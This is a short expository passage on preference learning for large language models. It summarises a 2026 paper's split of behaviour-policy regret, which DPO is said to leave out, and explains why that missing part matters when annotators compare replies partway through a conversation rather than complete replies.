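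*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to text. It splits behaviour-policy regret into two parts. The first matches DPO's objective, and the second measures how far the model that wrote the data would later depart from the optimal policy. According to the paper, DPO leaves out the second part and so treats its data as if the model being trained had written them.

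Whether this matters depends on what annotators compare. If they compare two complete replies to a prompt, and each reply counts as one action, nothing follows the reply and the second part is zero. If they compare replies partway through a conversation, the value of a reply also depends on what the model does next. For example, a clarifying question is worth less from a model that will misuse the answer, but an annotator who reads only the question can't tell which model asked it.
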